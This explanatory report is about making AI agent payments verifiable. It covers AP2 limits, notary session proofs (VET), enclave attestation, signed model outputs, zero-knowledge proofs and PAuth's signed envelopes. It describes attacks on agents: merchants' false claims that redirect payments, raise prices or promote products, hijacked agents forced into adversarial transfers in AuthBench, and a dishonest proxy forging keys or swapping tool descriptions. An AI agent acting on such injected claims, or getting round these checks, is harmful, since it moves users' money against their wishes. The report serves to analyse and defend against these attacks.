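Some of this protection is already available in AP2 to anyone who uses it. The researchers took purchases that merchants' false claims had corrupted, from tests of 27 models, and checked them against two of AP2's optional limits, a list of allowed payees and a maximum amount:

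| What the false claim did | Purchases | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Redirected the payment | 634 | The payee list rejected all |
| Raised the price above the one displayed | 534 | A maximum at the displayed price rejected all |
| Added an item without changing the total | 597 | The maximum accepted all |
| Promoted a more expensive product | 567 | A tight maximum rejected all, but a generous one didn't |

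This comparison left out AP2's limit on the items themselves. As defined, that limit should reject an added item too, because every item in the cart has to match an entry on the user's list.

None of A-VIP's checks on carts can detect the Selection Whisper attack. They correctly accepted all 68 carts the attack produced, because each contained a real product at its displayed price. A-VIP also asks the user to confirm when the agent has chosen something more expensive than the cheapest product that meets the request. This rule flagged all 68 carts, but it also interrupted honest purchases. Among 24 requests for which the more expensive product was the right answer, it asked for confirmation in all 16 where the user hadn't stated a budget and in none of the 8 where the user had.

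Louck and colleagues say that stating a budget removes the interruptions without weakening the protection. But the rule counts a budget as approval, so a user who had allowed $100 would apparently get no warning about the $80 shoes. The rule also fails to catch a dishonest merchant whose product is no more expensive than the alternative, and it doesn't protect users who approve every request without reading it.

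The researchers reported Vault Whisper to Google's bug bounty programme. Google accepted it as a moderate-severity bug and assigned an engineer, but the attack still worked on the current sample system when the researchers wrote their paper. They reported the attacks that use false claims separately, and Google was still reviewing those.

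## Evidence from services that do not sign their answers, December 2025 to 2026

AP2 depends on merchants agreeing to sign their checkouts, but most web services don't sign their answers. If an agent logs in to Citi's website and reads a balance of $1,200, it can't prove to Chase that Citi sent that number, even though the connection was encrypted.

The connection uses Transport Layer Security (TLS), the protocol behind "https" addresses. Citi and the agent's software agree on a secret session key, which keeps outsiders from reading or changing what they send. But TLS doesn't sign the data, as *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) explains. The agent's software holds the same key as Citi, so it could encrypt "$12,000" and claim that Citi sent it. Researchers have proposed a version of TLS that adds signatures, but each website would have to adopt it.

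### Proving what a website sent

There are ways to get evidence from existing websites without changing them. They all prevent the agent's software from forging a reply with the session key. In one method, an outside party called a notary takes part in the connection:

1. The agent's software and the notary set up the TLS connection to Citi together. Each gets only part of the session key. Citi sees an ordinary connection.
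2. The software asks for the balance with the notary's help, but the notary can't read the request or the reply.
3. The software commits to the encrypted reply, which means that it fixes the data without revealing it. The notary signs this commitment.
4. The software shows Chase the part of the reply that contains the balance and hides the rest, including the password it used. Chase checks that part against the notary's signature.

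The software can also prove a statement about hidden data. In an example from Allen and colleagues, Alice proves to a lender that the credit score on her bank's website is above 700, without revealing the score.

Chase now has to trust the notary as well as Citi. If the notary colluded with the agent's owner, they could combine their parts of the key and forge a reply. An owner who ran the notary could do this alone, so Chase should decide which notaries it accepts. Several independent organizations can also share the notary's role, so that no single one can cheat.

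A second method avoids the joint setup by sending the agent's encrypted traffic through a proxy that Chase trusts. Citi's response passes through the proxy, so the agent can't substitute a forgery later. An attacker who can reroute internet traffic may be able to defeat this method. A third method uses an enclave, a protected area of a computer, to fetch the page.

### VET and the untrusted host

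*VET Your Agent* (Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues, 2025) applies these methods to agents that run on somebody else's computer. The host runs the software that writes the prompts and calls the model and tools, so it could replace the model, alter the prompts or invent an output. The paper cites reports of developers who impersonated their own agents for financial gain. VET ("Verifiable Execution Traces") therefore treats the host as malicious but assumes the model provider and the other services are honest.

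Every agent in VET has a public Agent Identity Document, which lists the agent's model and tools, their web addresses, the type of proof each one needs and the keys for checking that proof. It also contains hashes of the code that turns the agent's text into web requests and extracts the answers. A hash of the whole document is the agent's ID, so the host can't substitute another model under the same ID.

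The host publishes a trace of the agent's calls with a proof for each. For a call that a notary signed, the verifier takes three steps:

1. It checks the notary's signature and confirms that the exchange was with the website listed in the document.
2. It checks that the request and the reply are consistent with the listed code.
3. It extracts the answer from the reply and compares it with the output that the host published.

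The verifier also checks that the calls are consistent with each other. If a price service returned $80, for example, the model's prompt has to contain $80. Different calls can use different types of proof, but an attacker who can break any one of them may be able to falsify the trace.

Grigor and colleagues measured the delay for short messages to five models. The average times in seconds were:

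| Model | Direct call | Enclave proxy | Notary, 1st message | Notary, 32nd message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.18 | 2.29 | 3.30 | 7.30 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.80 | 1.97 | 2.46 | 6.61 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.59 | 4.68 | 5.34 | 8.86 |
| Ministral 3B | 0.75 | 0.76 | 1.33 | 5.94 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.90 | 1.06 | 1.59 | 6.03 |

The paper describes the notary's overhead as typically below three times the direct call. That is true for first messages, but by the 32nd message the overhead was above that level for four of the five models. The overhead depends on the amount of data, and each request to a model resends the whole conversation. Looking up a balance is a single exchange, so the first-message figures are a better guide to it. However, the public notary in the tests accepted replies of at most 16 kilobytes, less than many web pages.

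VET doesn't guarantee that a proof is recent, so a host could present last month's balance with a valid proof. The host could also run the agent ten times and publish only the result it liked. Grigor and colleagues suggest adding cryptographic timestamps to address old proofs, but they leave selective publishing as an open problem.

### Enclaves and remote attestation

An enclave, or trusted execution environment, uses the processor to isolate a program from the rest of the computer, including the operating system. The hardware can also sign a statement about which program is running there, which is called remote attestation. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) uses this to show that an agent's answers passed through a safety filter:

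1. The developer publishes the code of a program that contains the filter, and runs it in an enclave. The private agent runs inside this program.
2. The hardware computes a hash of the program, called a measurement.
3. For each message from a user, the program produces a response and obtains a signed attestation. This contains the measurement and a hash of the message and response.
4. The user checks the signature, compares the measurement with the one expected for the published code, and recomputes the hash of the message and response.

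Certification of Symbolic Transaction (CST), the 2015 design in which companies sent hashes of their code, lacked this kind of evidence. Attestation could also help a bank that receives calls from a runtime such as FIDES, whose owner can switch off the policy checks. If the measurement included that setting, the bank could tell whether the checks were on.

An attestation doesn't show that the program's inputs were true. Forough, Kogias and Haddadi (2026) stress in *When Agents Handle Secrets*, their survey of enclaves for agents, that an attested tool can still return harmful instructions and an attested agent can still mislead. For example, an enclave wouldn't protect an agent from the shop's false claim about the $60 shoes. A model poisoned before it was loaded will also pass attestation.

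The recipient has to trust the chip's manufacturer, which could issue valid attestations for a fake enclave, and whoever has physical access to the machine. Allen and colleagues explain that current server enclaves encrypt identical data identically, which makes them faster but allowed the TEE.Fail attack, carried out with a device attached to the memory. This weakness is serious if the agent's owner is the suspected cheat and keeps the computer at home, so some recent designs also attest that the machine is in a secured data center.

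Enclaves add little overhead. Allen and colleagues report less than 7% for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and almost none for one with 70 billion.

### Chains of attested machines

Suppose a user's assistant asks a specialist agent to find a flight, and the specialist calls a booking tool. All three run in enclaves, each on a different company's hardware. The assistant can check the specialist's attestation, and the specialist can check the tool's, but Forough and colleagues point out that this doesn't automatically give the user a reason to trust the tool. Whether the user has one depends on what each attestation covers and whether the user authorized the specialist to vouch for others.

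No surveyed enclave design can combine such attestations by itself. A full solution would need to establish that every attestation is recent and unrevoked. It would also have to track where each result came from and what each agent was allowed to delegate, and still be quick to check.

Some designs solve parts of this. *AI Identity* (2026) describes CrossGuard, a system that lets enclaves on Intel and AMD hardware verify each other. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) proposes that each entry in an agent's signed record of its actions refer to a fresh attestation of the machine. A reviewer could then check the machine's state when the agent acted.

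Even a complete set of attestations would only show which code ran at each step. If the user asked for a refundable ticket and the assistant did not pass this on to the specialist, every attestation would still be valid.

When Citi has signed a balance, Chase needs evidence about the machines that handled it only if they changed the value or computed something from it that Chase can't recompute.

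### AEX and signed model outputs

A model provider can also sign its own answers. Guan (2026), in *AEX*, proposes a way to add such signatures to existing model services. The main concern is intermediaries, such as unofficial resellers that claim to offer a well-known model. AEX works as follows:

1. The client sends its request with a nonce.
2. The provider hashes the request together with the nonce, hashes the response, and signs a statement that contains both hashes.
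3. The client recomputes the hashes and checks the signature.

Models often send a response in small pieces as they write it. AEX links these pieces in a chain. In simplified form, with H as the hash function, r as the hash of the request and cᵢ as piece number i:

chain₀ = H(r)

chainᵢ = H(chainᵢ₋₁, H(i, cᵢ))

The provider signs the last value. If an intermediary drops, alters or reorders a piece, the client's result won't match.

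Some changes to requests are legitimate, such as safety instructions that a company's gateway adds to each one. The gateway then signs a receipt that links the hash of the original request to the hash of the new one, and the client decides whether to trust that gateway.

In Burrows, Abadi and Needham's terms, the provider has jurisdiction over what it returned but not over the facts mentioned in the text. Suppose the agent's owner writes in the prompt that the Citi balance is $12,000 and asks for a quarter of it. The model answers $3,000 and the provider signs the exchange. Chase can verify that the model gave this answer to this prompt, but it still has no evidence about the balance. (Citi could sign its own tool result, as in several designs for signed receipts from 2026.)

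Guan states that AEX doesn't prove that a response is true, that the provider used particular model weights, or that the provider added no hidden prompt. In tests with a simulated provider, verifying a response took a median of 0.5 to 1.5 milliseconds.

### Zero-knowledge proofs of computation

Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, objects to signed receipts because they come from the party whose cheating the client wants to detect. A provider could charge for a large model, run a cheaper one and still sign the result.

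A zero-knowledge proof lets one party prove a statement without revealing the private data behind it. The provider publishes a commitment to its model's weights, then proves, without revealing the weights, that the committed model produced a particular output. The client has to trust only the cryptography and the software that checks the proof, not the provider, a notary or a chip maker.

In December 2025, Grigor and colleagues thought such proofs were practical only for small and medium-sized networks, about the size of GPT-2. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reported that an earlier system, zkLLM, took 388 seconds to prove one inference by a model with 7 billion parameters. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* presented FlashProve, which works on a model with 400 billion parameters.

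Solberg (2026) reports in *Sable* that FlashProve handles about 111 tokens per second on one graphics processor and that each proof is about 18.8 megabytes. By default, a proof covers only the model's most likely next token after a passage of text. The paper also presents Sable, a system that proves a whole reply. Proving a 4,096-token sequence for a model with 32 billion parameters takes 92.5 seconds and costs 6.4 cents. Sable's proofs aren't zero-knowledge and would gradually leak private weights, so the system suits models whose weights are already public.

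Both systems replace the model's usual floating-point arithmetic with exact integer arithmetic, which changes some of its answers. Sable's integer version of the 32-billion-parameter model picked the same next token as the original 86.3% of the time. Song argues that this proves something about a substitute, not about the model that providers run.

FlashProve-Next instead checks random samples of the original computation and allows for rounding errors. With its default settings, a provider could do just under half of the computation wrongly and still pass. Song also says the system does not prove that outputs from outside tools are true.

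### Trust and cost compared

| Evidence | Whom the recipient trusts | What it proves | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider's signature (AEX) | The provider | The provider returned this output for this request | 0.5 to 1.5 milliseconds to verify, in simulation |
| Session proof (VET) | The notary and the website | The website sent this reply | 1.2 to 1.8 times a direct call for a first message, up to 7.9 times by the 32nd |
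| Enclave attestation | The chip maker and whoever guards the machine | This code ran and produced this output | Under 7% extra for an 8-billion-parameter model |
| Zero-knowledge proof (FlashProve) | The cryptography and the checking software | The committed model produced this output | 71 to 93 times the time the model takes to read a prompt, according to Song |

An agent can combine several of these methods. Grigor and colleagues built a trading agent, VeriTrade, that fetches market prices and asks Claude Haiku 4.5 what to trade. The prices are public, so an enclave proxy can fetch them without putting secrets at risk. The calls to Claude include a secret access key and possibly private prompts, so VeriTrade uses a notary that can't read them. A decision takes 5.8 seconds this way, compared with 4.2 seconds if the calls to Claude also go through an enclave. The researchers considered the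 extra delay acceptable for an agent that trades only periodically.

A signature from Citi on the balance would take less computation than a session proof and wouldn't require a notary. But Citi would have to agree to provide one, whereas a notary can work with Citi's existing website.

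## Envelopes that tie each operand to its computation, March 2026

If Citi did agree to sign the balance, Chase would know that it was $1,200. But the agent is asking Chase to transfer $300, a number that Citi never signed, and Chase can't tell whether $300 is right without knowing what the user wanted.

In March 2026, Sharma and colleagues proposed PAuth ("Precise Task-Scoped Implicit Authorization"), a system that gives Chase both pieces of information. The user signs the text of the task, and every service involved receives a copy. Each service works out which calls it should receive for that task and writes a symbolic description of each one, called a slice. It answers each call with an envelope, which contains the value, the expression that produced it and the service's signature. Submitting the task authorizes the calls it requires, so the user doesn't grant separate permissions.

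Sharma and colleagues compare this to buying a house through an escrow company, which pays out the buyer's money as the purchase contract requires. The contract might say that the inspector gets a fee if the inspection passes and the seller gets the rest at closing. The buyer doesn't have to approve each payment, and the company can't take more money from the buyer's account next month. In PAuth, the agent takes the place of the escrow company, but each service checks the agent's instructions against the contract.

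### Amounts that nobody knows at the time of consent

An OAuth scope such as "make transfers" covers any amount to anyone. Narrower scopes, such as `transfer_up_to_500`, soon become too numerous. A bank with 50 possible recipients and 20 bands of amounts would need 1,000 scopes, and each would still let the agent pay the wrong amount within its band. None could specify an amount that depends on a reply another bank has yet to send.

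Rich Authorization Requests, the OAuth extension that can hold an exact amount and payee, works well for "pay Bob $100". It can also handle some values that a program doesn't have yet. Lodderstedt and colleagues describe a program that requests access to a medical record without having the record's number. The user picks the record during consent, and the authorization server adds the number to the permission. But this only works if someone knows the value at the time of consent. If a user approves a payment of a quarter of their Citi balance before the agent has looked up the balance, Chase's authorization server has no figure to add.

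The extension lets each service define its own fields, so Chase could create one that means "a quarter of the Citi balance". But the standard has no common language for such formulas and no general way to compare one set of details with another. Chase would also still need a balance it could trust. It would have to build something like PAuth inside an OAuth field.

Another option is to ask the user once the agent has found the amount. *OAuth 2.0 RAR Metadata and Error Signaling* (Zehavi, 2026) is a draft addition to the standard that would let a service that refuses a call for lack of permission return the exact details the program should request. An agent that tried to pay $300 could then request permission for $300, and the user would see that figure. But the user would have to compare it with their Citi balance and redo the division. In a longer task they would have to do this for every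 payment.

Permissions can also accumulate during a long task. The Agentic AI Foundation, which oversees MCP, says that under the protocol's July 2026 revision, programs should keep the scopes they have already requested when they ask for more. PAuth is meant to leave no permissions in place after the task ends.

The policies in CaMeL and FIDES don't solve this problem either, because they apply to every task alike. For example, a company might forbid agents to email outside addresses without a manager's approval. Sharma and colleagues call such rules access control. They distinguish this from authorization, which concerns what an agent may do for one user on one occasion, and a company can use both.

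### A quarter of the Citi balance

Suppose the user asks the agent to pay Citi a quarter of their Citi balance from their Chase account, if the balance is more than $1,000. Chase derives this slice:

```
let bal = Citi.getBalance(USER_ID)
assert bal > 1000
Chase.transfer(USER_ID, CITI_ID, bal / 4)
```

The first line names the balance that Citi reports, the second is a condition, and the third is the call that Chase expects. The figure $300 doesn't appear in the slice because Chase derives the slice before anyone has looked up the balance.

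Sharma and colleagues write an envelope in angle brackets, with the value first and its expression second. The task then runs as follows:

1. The user reviews the task and submits it. Citi and Chase each receive the signed text and derive their own slices.
2. The agent calls `Citi.getBalance`. Citi's slice allows the call, so Citi returns ⟨1200, Citi.getBalance(USER_ID)⟩ and signs it.
3. The agent divides 1,200 by four. It calls `Chase.transfer` with the amount ⟨300, Citi.getBalance(USER_ID)/4⟩ and attaches Citi's envelope. The agent's own envelope has no signature, since Chase wouldn't trust one.
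4. Chase verifies Citi's signature and sets `bal` to 1,200.
5. Chase checks that 1,200 is more than 1,000, then computes 1,200 / 4 = 300.
6. Chase compares the result with the amount in the call, and the account and recipient with those in its slice. Everything matches, so Chase makes the transfer.

The agent can do the division in code, work it out itself, or ask another model, because Chase repeats the calculation. If the agent makes a mistake, its amount won't match Chase's. This lets the agent work on a value without anyone having to trust the result.

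If a call doesn't match the slice, Chase asks the user whether to allow it. Here are some calls that would lead to a question:

| What the agent sends | Why it doesn't match |
|---|---|
| $301 to Citi | A quarter of 1,200 is 300 |
| $300 to someone else | The slice names Citi as the recipient |
| $3,000, with a balance of $12,000 that the agent made up | Citi didn't sign the balance |
| $300, without an envelope from Citi | Chase has no balance to divide |
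| $225, with a signed balance of $900 | The balance is below the user's limit |

Chase asks in the fourth case even if the agent has guessed the correct amount.

PAuth and Certification of Symbolic Transaction, which share an author, both attach a symbolic record of origin to each signed value. In PAuth, the record consists of calls to services instead of hashes of their code. The recipient also needs no proof tool, since it only compares expressions and does some arithmetic.

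The three forms of permission compare as follows:

| | OAuth scope | Rich Authorization Requests | PAuth |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the user approves | A type of action | An action with particular values | The task |
| "Pay Bob $100" | Any transfer can go through | Only this payment can | Only this payment can |
| "Pay a quarter of my Citi balance" | Any transfer can go through | Someone must supply the amount first | Chase computes the amount |
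| When the user is asked | Once, at the start | Whenever new values come up | When a call doesn't match the task |
| Who reads the task | The agent | The agent | The agent and every service involved |

The last row shows a disadvantage of PAuth. A bank that receives the whole task may learn what the user is buying and why, whereas AP2 is designed to hide the cart from the company that provides the card.

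### Three services in a row

A value may pass through several services before it reaches the one that acts on it. Sharma and colleagues illustrate this with three services, F, G and H, which have the functions f, g and h. Service H translates the user's task into a program equivalent to this one:

```
x = F.f(1)
y = G.g(x + 1)
H.h(2 * y + 100)
```

Substituting each line into the next gives H its slice, `H.h(2*G.g(F.f(1)+1)+100)`. The agent then works through the task:

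1. It calls F with the number 1. This number comes straight from the task, so its expression is simply 1. F returns 5 in a signed envelope, ⟨5, F.f(1)⟩.
2. The agent adds 1 and calls G with ⟨6, F.f(1)+1⟩, attaching F's envelope. G replaces F.f(1) with 5, gets 6 and accepts the call. It returns ⟨17, G.g(F.f(1)+1)⟩, signed.
3. The agent doubles 17, adds 100 and calls H with ⟨134, 2\*G.g(F.f(1)+1)+100⟩, attaching G's envelope.
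4. H confirms that the expression is the one in its slice. It then replaces G.g(F.f(1)+1) with 17 and computes 2 × 17 + 100 = 134, which matches the call.

The expression in each envelope contains the expressions of the input values. H can therefore check from G's envelope that 17 is G's answer for the input F.f(1)+1. If G had signed only the number 17, the agent could have called G with a different input and passed off the result as the answer for F.f(1)+1.

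H doesn't see F's envelope or learn that F returned 5. It relies on G to have checked that the 6 was correct, just as G relied on F for the 5. This saves H from repeating the earlier calls, but H has to trust G to check its own inputs as well as to answer truthfully.

The expressions must also agree across services. H can recognize G's envelope only if H's slice describes the call to G the same way the envelope does. In a demonstration that ran each service separately, Sharma and colleagues gave every service a description of the functions that the other relevant services offered.

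### From the task to a set of rules

A service prepares for a task before the agent makes any calls. Sharma and colleagues use the example of a user who is thinking of buying a pair of Aurora headphones. If the headphones are in stock and cost less than $150, the agent should put one pair in the cart and pay the total by bank transfer to an account that the user specifies. The preparation has four steps:

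1. **Translation.** A language model chosen by the service turns the task into a short program. The model receives the task and a description of each tool, including the fields that the tool returns.
2. **Checking.** Ordinary software parses the program, rejects anything outside the permitted grammar and removes code that can have no effect. If the translation fails, the service uses an empty program, which authorizes no calls.
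3. **Slicing.** For each tool call, the software keeps only the parts of the program that affect the call's operands or determine whether it happens.
4. **Compilation.** The software turns each slice into rules that it can check quickly when a call arrives.

The translation is the only step that uses a language model. At this stage the model hasn't read any web pages or emails, so a line planted in a product description can't change the program. The agent also doesn't write the program that later checks its calls. In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a review of 89 sources, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) likewise argue that an agent that plans a task isn't inherently trustworthy and that something else has to evaluate its proposed actions.

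The permitted grammar is a small subset of Python. The program is a single function that can call only the services' tools and five helpers: `min`, `max`, `len`, `first` and `last`. It can use conditions, but not nested conditions or loops. To find the cheapest of several products, for example, the model has to use `min` instead of comparing them one by one.

If a task needs repeated actions that the helpers can't express, the model writes out each repetition. The model's instructions suggest that five or six items are typically enough. If a user asked to process 12 items and the program covered only six, the service would have no rules for the other six and would have to ask the user about them.

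The idea of a slice comes from program analysis, where it means the part of a program that can affect a particular variable. In simplified form, the bank's slice for the headphones is:

```
let item = shop.get_product_details("Aurora headphones")
assert item.stock > 0
assert item.price < 150
let cart = shop.get_cart_summary()
bank.send_money(SHOP_ACCOUNT, cart.total, "Order payment", DATE)
```

This compiles into five rules. Three specify the exact recipient, subject and date. One requires the amount to equal the cart total that the shop reported, and the last contains the conditions on stock and price. The step that adds the headphones to the cart isn't in the payment's slice, because the payment doesn't use its result. That step has a separate slice at the shop, and this slice allows the agent to add one pair if the conditions hold.

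A task can also lead to the same tool through different branches. For example, a user might ask the agent to pay a quarter of a balance if it exceeds $1,000, and all of it otherwise. The bank then needs two variants of the transfer rules, each with its own condition and amount. A call has to satisfy every rule in a single variant, so the agent can't combine the condition from one branch with the amount from the other.

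### Checking a call as it arrives

When the agent calls a tool, the service does the following:

1. It verifies the signatures on the envelopes attached to the call.
2. It looks up the rules for that tool and replaces the symbolic values in them with the values from the envelopes. If one expression contains another, it starts with the innermost.
3. It checks the conditions, then compares every operand with the value that its rule requires.
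4. If everything matches, it carries out the call, puts the result in a new envelope with the expression that produced it, and signs the envelope. Otherwise it asks the user.

In the headphones example, the agent first asks the shop for the product's details. The shop's rules for this call have no conditions and only require the right product name. The shop returns a price of $120 and a stock of five, which satisfy the conditions for the next two calls. If the agent tried to add the headphones to the cart without first looking them up, the shop would find no envelope with the price and wouldn't allow the call automatically.

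Tools often return more than one value. A shop, for example, might return a list of items, each with a name, a price and a seller. The software stores each value under a path such as `items.0.price`, so a rule can refer to the first item's price without involving the rest of the reply.

None of these checks depends on how the agent decided to make the call. The agent can follow a plan, write its own code or guess which tool to use next, as long as the call and its envelopes match the rules.

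### Values that the task leaves to the agent

Some operands, such as a polite payment reference or the nicest of five hotels, have no formula. For these, the slice contains NonDet (short for "nondeterministic") in place of an expression. The service can't use the envelope to check such a value, so it must either accept the agent's choice or ask the user.

How much this matters depends on the operand. If a bank accepts whatever payment reference the agent writes, a hijacked agent could put private information in it, but couldn't change the amount or the recipient, because separate rules still apply to those. Choosing a hotel, however, can determine both who gets paid and how much. The envelopes can show at most that the hotel was on the list and that the price is the one the hotel stated.

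Under default denial, a service refuses any call that has no matching rule. This is also the main protection against mistakes by the model that translates the task. If the model misreads "a quarter" as "a fifth", Chase will expect $240 and will ask the user when an honest agent requests $300. The mistake would cause a wrong payment without Chase asking the user only if the agent also requested $240.

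Sharma and colleagues conclude that translation errors will cause unnecessary questions far more often than unauthorized payments. This is reasonable if the errors are random, but less reassuring if the agent and the service use the same model, because both might misread an unclear sentence in the same way. The researchers assume that the user's task is unambiguous, and suggest that an agent could restate an unclear task and have the user confirm it before acting.

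The questions should be easier to answer than OAuth's because each is about a particular action, such as "Do you want to transfer $100 to Bob?" To answer an OAuth question like "Do you want to let this agent make transfers?", the user has to imagine everything the agent might do.

### AuthBench

To test PAuth, Sharma and colleagues built a benchmark called AuthBench. (A different benchmark with the same name, from *Do Coding Agents Understand Least-Privilege Authorization?*, tests whether models can work out which files a coding agent needs.) Most of the tasks come from *AgentDojo* (2024), some of whose tasks chain as many as 18 tool calls. The researchers added a shopping suite in which one service needs data from another:

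| Suite | Tasks | Adversarial calls |
|---|---|---|
| Banking | 16 | 52 |
| Slack | 19 | 73 |
| Workspace (email, calendar and files) | 40 | 205 |
| Travel | 20 | 200 |
| Shopping | 5 | 104 |
| Total | 100 | 634 |

PAuth assumes that an attacker has already tricked the agent, so the researchers designed harmful calls for each task and forced the agent to make them, whatever its model would have decided. Some calls changed an operand, such as the amount or the recipient, while others used a different tool or skipped a condition. In one, an agent that is supposed to buy headphones instead tries to send $10,000 to another account.

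With the original wording, 71 of the 100 tasks went through without a question to the user. The researchers then refined the wording. For example, some AgentDojo tasks require the agent to read part of its instructions from a file, and they moved those instructions into the task itself. With the refined wording, all 100 tasks went through without a question, and PAuth stopped all 634 adversarial calls. The results were the same on AgentDojo and on OpenClaw, the self-hosted agent. OAuth scopes would have let through the calls that changed only the operands.

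"Stopped" means that the call didn't match and the service would ask the user to approve it. A user who approves every request without reading it would still send $10,000 to the attacker. But PAuth prompts users far less often than a system that confirms every call, so they have less reason to start approving requests unread. Of the 100 tasks, 44 needed at least three tool calls and 26 needed at least five.

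One of the banking tasks shows why a user would struggle to check those calls. After moving house, the user asks the agent to update their address and standing orders, and to refund 10.00 that a friend has just sent. The task doesn't give the friend's account number. The program searches the ten most recent transactions for the first payment of exactly 10.00 into the user's account and sends 10.00 back to the sender. The bank can check all of this from its own records. If it asked the user instead, they would have to recognize the friend's account number. However, the program treats anyone who sent that amount as the friend.

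In a shopping task, the user wants the cheapest item but won't spend more than $80. The bank's rules for the payment include this budget, so if an agent tries to pay when every item costs more than $80, no rule will match the payment. The five shopping tasks have between 13 and 24 rules each, and some depend on what another service has returned.

The 634 adversarial calls are weaker evidence than their number suggests. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that once the program for a task is correct, the later steps are deterministic and produce the right decisions. The benchmark therefore mostly tests whether the model translates 100 tasks into programs correctly. A model that mistranslated 3% of tasks would still have about a 5% chance of getting all 100 right.

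The tasks were also easier than many real requests because they had little ambiguity, all the necessary tools were available, and none depended on an earlier conversation. Users won't normally reword their requests to suit a translator, so the 71 tasks that worked as originally written may better indicate how often people would be asked questions.

The result doesn't seem to depend on which model is used. Sharma and colleagues tried GPT-4.1, GPT-5-Mini, Gemini-3-Flash-Preview and Sonnet-4.5, and report that none of the four made errors of either kind on the AgentDojo cases.

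Other researchers have tested simpler checks at the service. *Compromise Is Not Consequence* (2026) uses a handwritten list of the actions and resources each task permits, and the service compares every call with that list. This avoids translation errors, but somebody has to write the list for every task. In *The Agent Clicks Approve*, Hossen (2026) reports that a service-side check of fixed values against the user's task refused unauthorized requests in all 70 attacked runs and allowed the requested action in all 73 authorized runs. Neither design handles an amount that depends on another service's reply.

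### What adoption would require

Translating a task costs $0.002 to $0.038 in model usage, depending on the model and the suite. Gemini-3-Flash-Preview was the cheapest model. Each service has to pay for its own translation, because reusing another service's translation would mean trusting it. Preparing a task that involves three services would cost about $0.006 to $0.114. The later checks cost very little by comparison.

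This is a small burden for a bank transfer but may not be worthwhile for looking up the weather. Sharma and colleagues suggest that websites adopt PAuth according to how sensitive they are. Highly sensitive sites, such as banks, would run it themselves, and sites with little at stake would keep using OAuth.

For those in between, a company could run a proxy between its employees' agents and the websites. The proxy would hold the OAuth tokens and check each call against the employee's task before passing it on. The websites wouldn't need to change anything, but they would have to trust the proxy, since it could use the tokens for any purpose.

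Services that run PAuth themselves don't have to rewrite their tools, because its implementation is middleware for MCP that sits between the agent and a tool, checks the incoming call and wraps the result in an envelope. But a service needs access to a language model, and it must describe the data its tools return, which is generally optional today. It also has to recognize the user's signature on the task and know the public keys of the services whose envelopes it accepts.

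If a user has been discussing their credit card bill and then says "pay a quarter of it", that sentence doesn't contain enough information for Chase to derive a slice. Sharma and colleagues propose that the agent use the conversation to write a complete version of the task, which the user confirms and the services then treat as what the user wants. The user approves once instead of several times, but that approval becomes important because a hijacked agent could write "pay half of my Citi balance" in the new version. If the user missed the change and signed it, Chase would correctly compute $600 and pay it.

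## Testing the argument that envelopes resist tampering, 2026

Sharma and colleagues claim that PAuth stays secure however the agent behaves, as long as a few assumptions hold. Written out as an argument, the claim has six premises:

1. Nobody but a service can produce that service's signature.
2. The user signs exactly the text that appears on the screen.
3. Encryption protects the connections between the parties.
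4. Each service's language model translates the task correctly.
5. Each service tells the truth about the data for which it is the authority.
6. The user reads the task carefully before submitting it.

The conclusion is that whenever Chase makes a transfer without asking the user, the amount and recipient are the ones the task calls for.

Not every version of the paper assumes a careful user. *PAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) lists only the screen, the connections, the translation and the services' truthfulness as things the design has to trust, while *Beyond OAuth* also lists the user.

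The consequences in the table below follow from the design but aren't spelled out in the paper. The replies are from Sharma and colleagues.

| If this fails | Then | Their reply |
|---|---|---|
| Signatures | The agent can sign a false balance as Citi | They assume that signatures work |
| The screen | The user signs a task they never saw | They assume an authentic screen |
| Encryption | An outsider can read the task and the balance, and can copy envelopes | OAuth makes the same assumption |
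| Translation | Chase expects the wrong call | Chase will usually just ask an unnecessary question |
| Truthful services | Chase calculates from a false balance | This is outside the scope of authorization |
| The careful user | The services carry out a task that the user didn't want | The agent should restate unclear tasks for the user to confirm |

The argument also requires Chase to have Citi's real public key, an accurate description of Citi's tools and a recent balance, and to know how many times to pay. None of these requirements is on the list.

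### Public keys and tool descriptions

In the implementation, an untrusted proxy passes the services' public keys to one another at startup. Sharma and colleagues don't describe any other way for Chase to confirm that a key belongs to Citi. If there is none, a dishonest proxy working with the agent could defeat the whole scheme:

1. The proxy generates a key pair and gives Chase the public key, saying that it is Citi's.
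2. The agent writes the envelope ⟨12000, Citi.getBalance(USER_ID)⟩ and signs it with the matching private key.
3. Chase verifies the signature, divides 12,000 by four and expects a transfer of $3,000.
4. The agent requests $3,000, and Chase pays.

The signature matches the key that Chase was using, so nobody has forged it. Encryption doesn't help, because Chase never connects to Citi. The code that Amazon gave to shops in 2011 had a similar flaw, because it checked signatures with whatever certificate the message pointed to.

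This is easy to repair, and the proxy may only be a shortcut in a research prototype. Chase could download Citi's key from Citi's website over an encrypted connection. *From Conversations to Commitments* (Eberhardt and Habiba, 2026), a design study of agents that book hotel rooms for an airline's stranded passengers, describes two standard ways to publish keys. With `did:web`, an organization puts its key on a domain it controls. Anyone who relies on that key also relies on the internet's domain name system and on website certificates, and the method keeps no history of earlier keys. With `did:plc`, a directory records every key change, and the account's own keys have to sign each one. The history matters in a dispute because someone checking an old envelope needs to know which key Citi was using at the time.

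Eberhardt and Habiba add that controlling an account's key doesn't show that the holder is authorized to commit the organization to anything. Chase would still have to decide that the holder of this key can vouch for customers' balances on Citi's behalf.

The proxy also passes on the descriptions of the services' tools, and it can do harm by altering them, without any false key. Suppose `Citi.getBalance` returns a record with two fields, an amount owed of $1,200 and a credit limit of $12,000. If the proxy swaps the descriptions of the two fields, Chase's model will write a program that pays a quarter of the credit limit rather than the amount owed. Citi will recognize the call to `getBalance` as the one it expected and sign a truthful record. Chase will then read the wrong field and pay $3,000. Sharma and colleagues don't discuss this attack.

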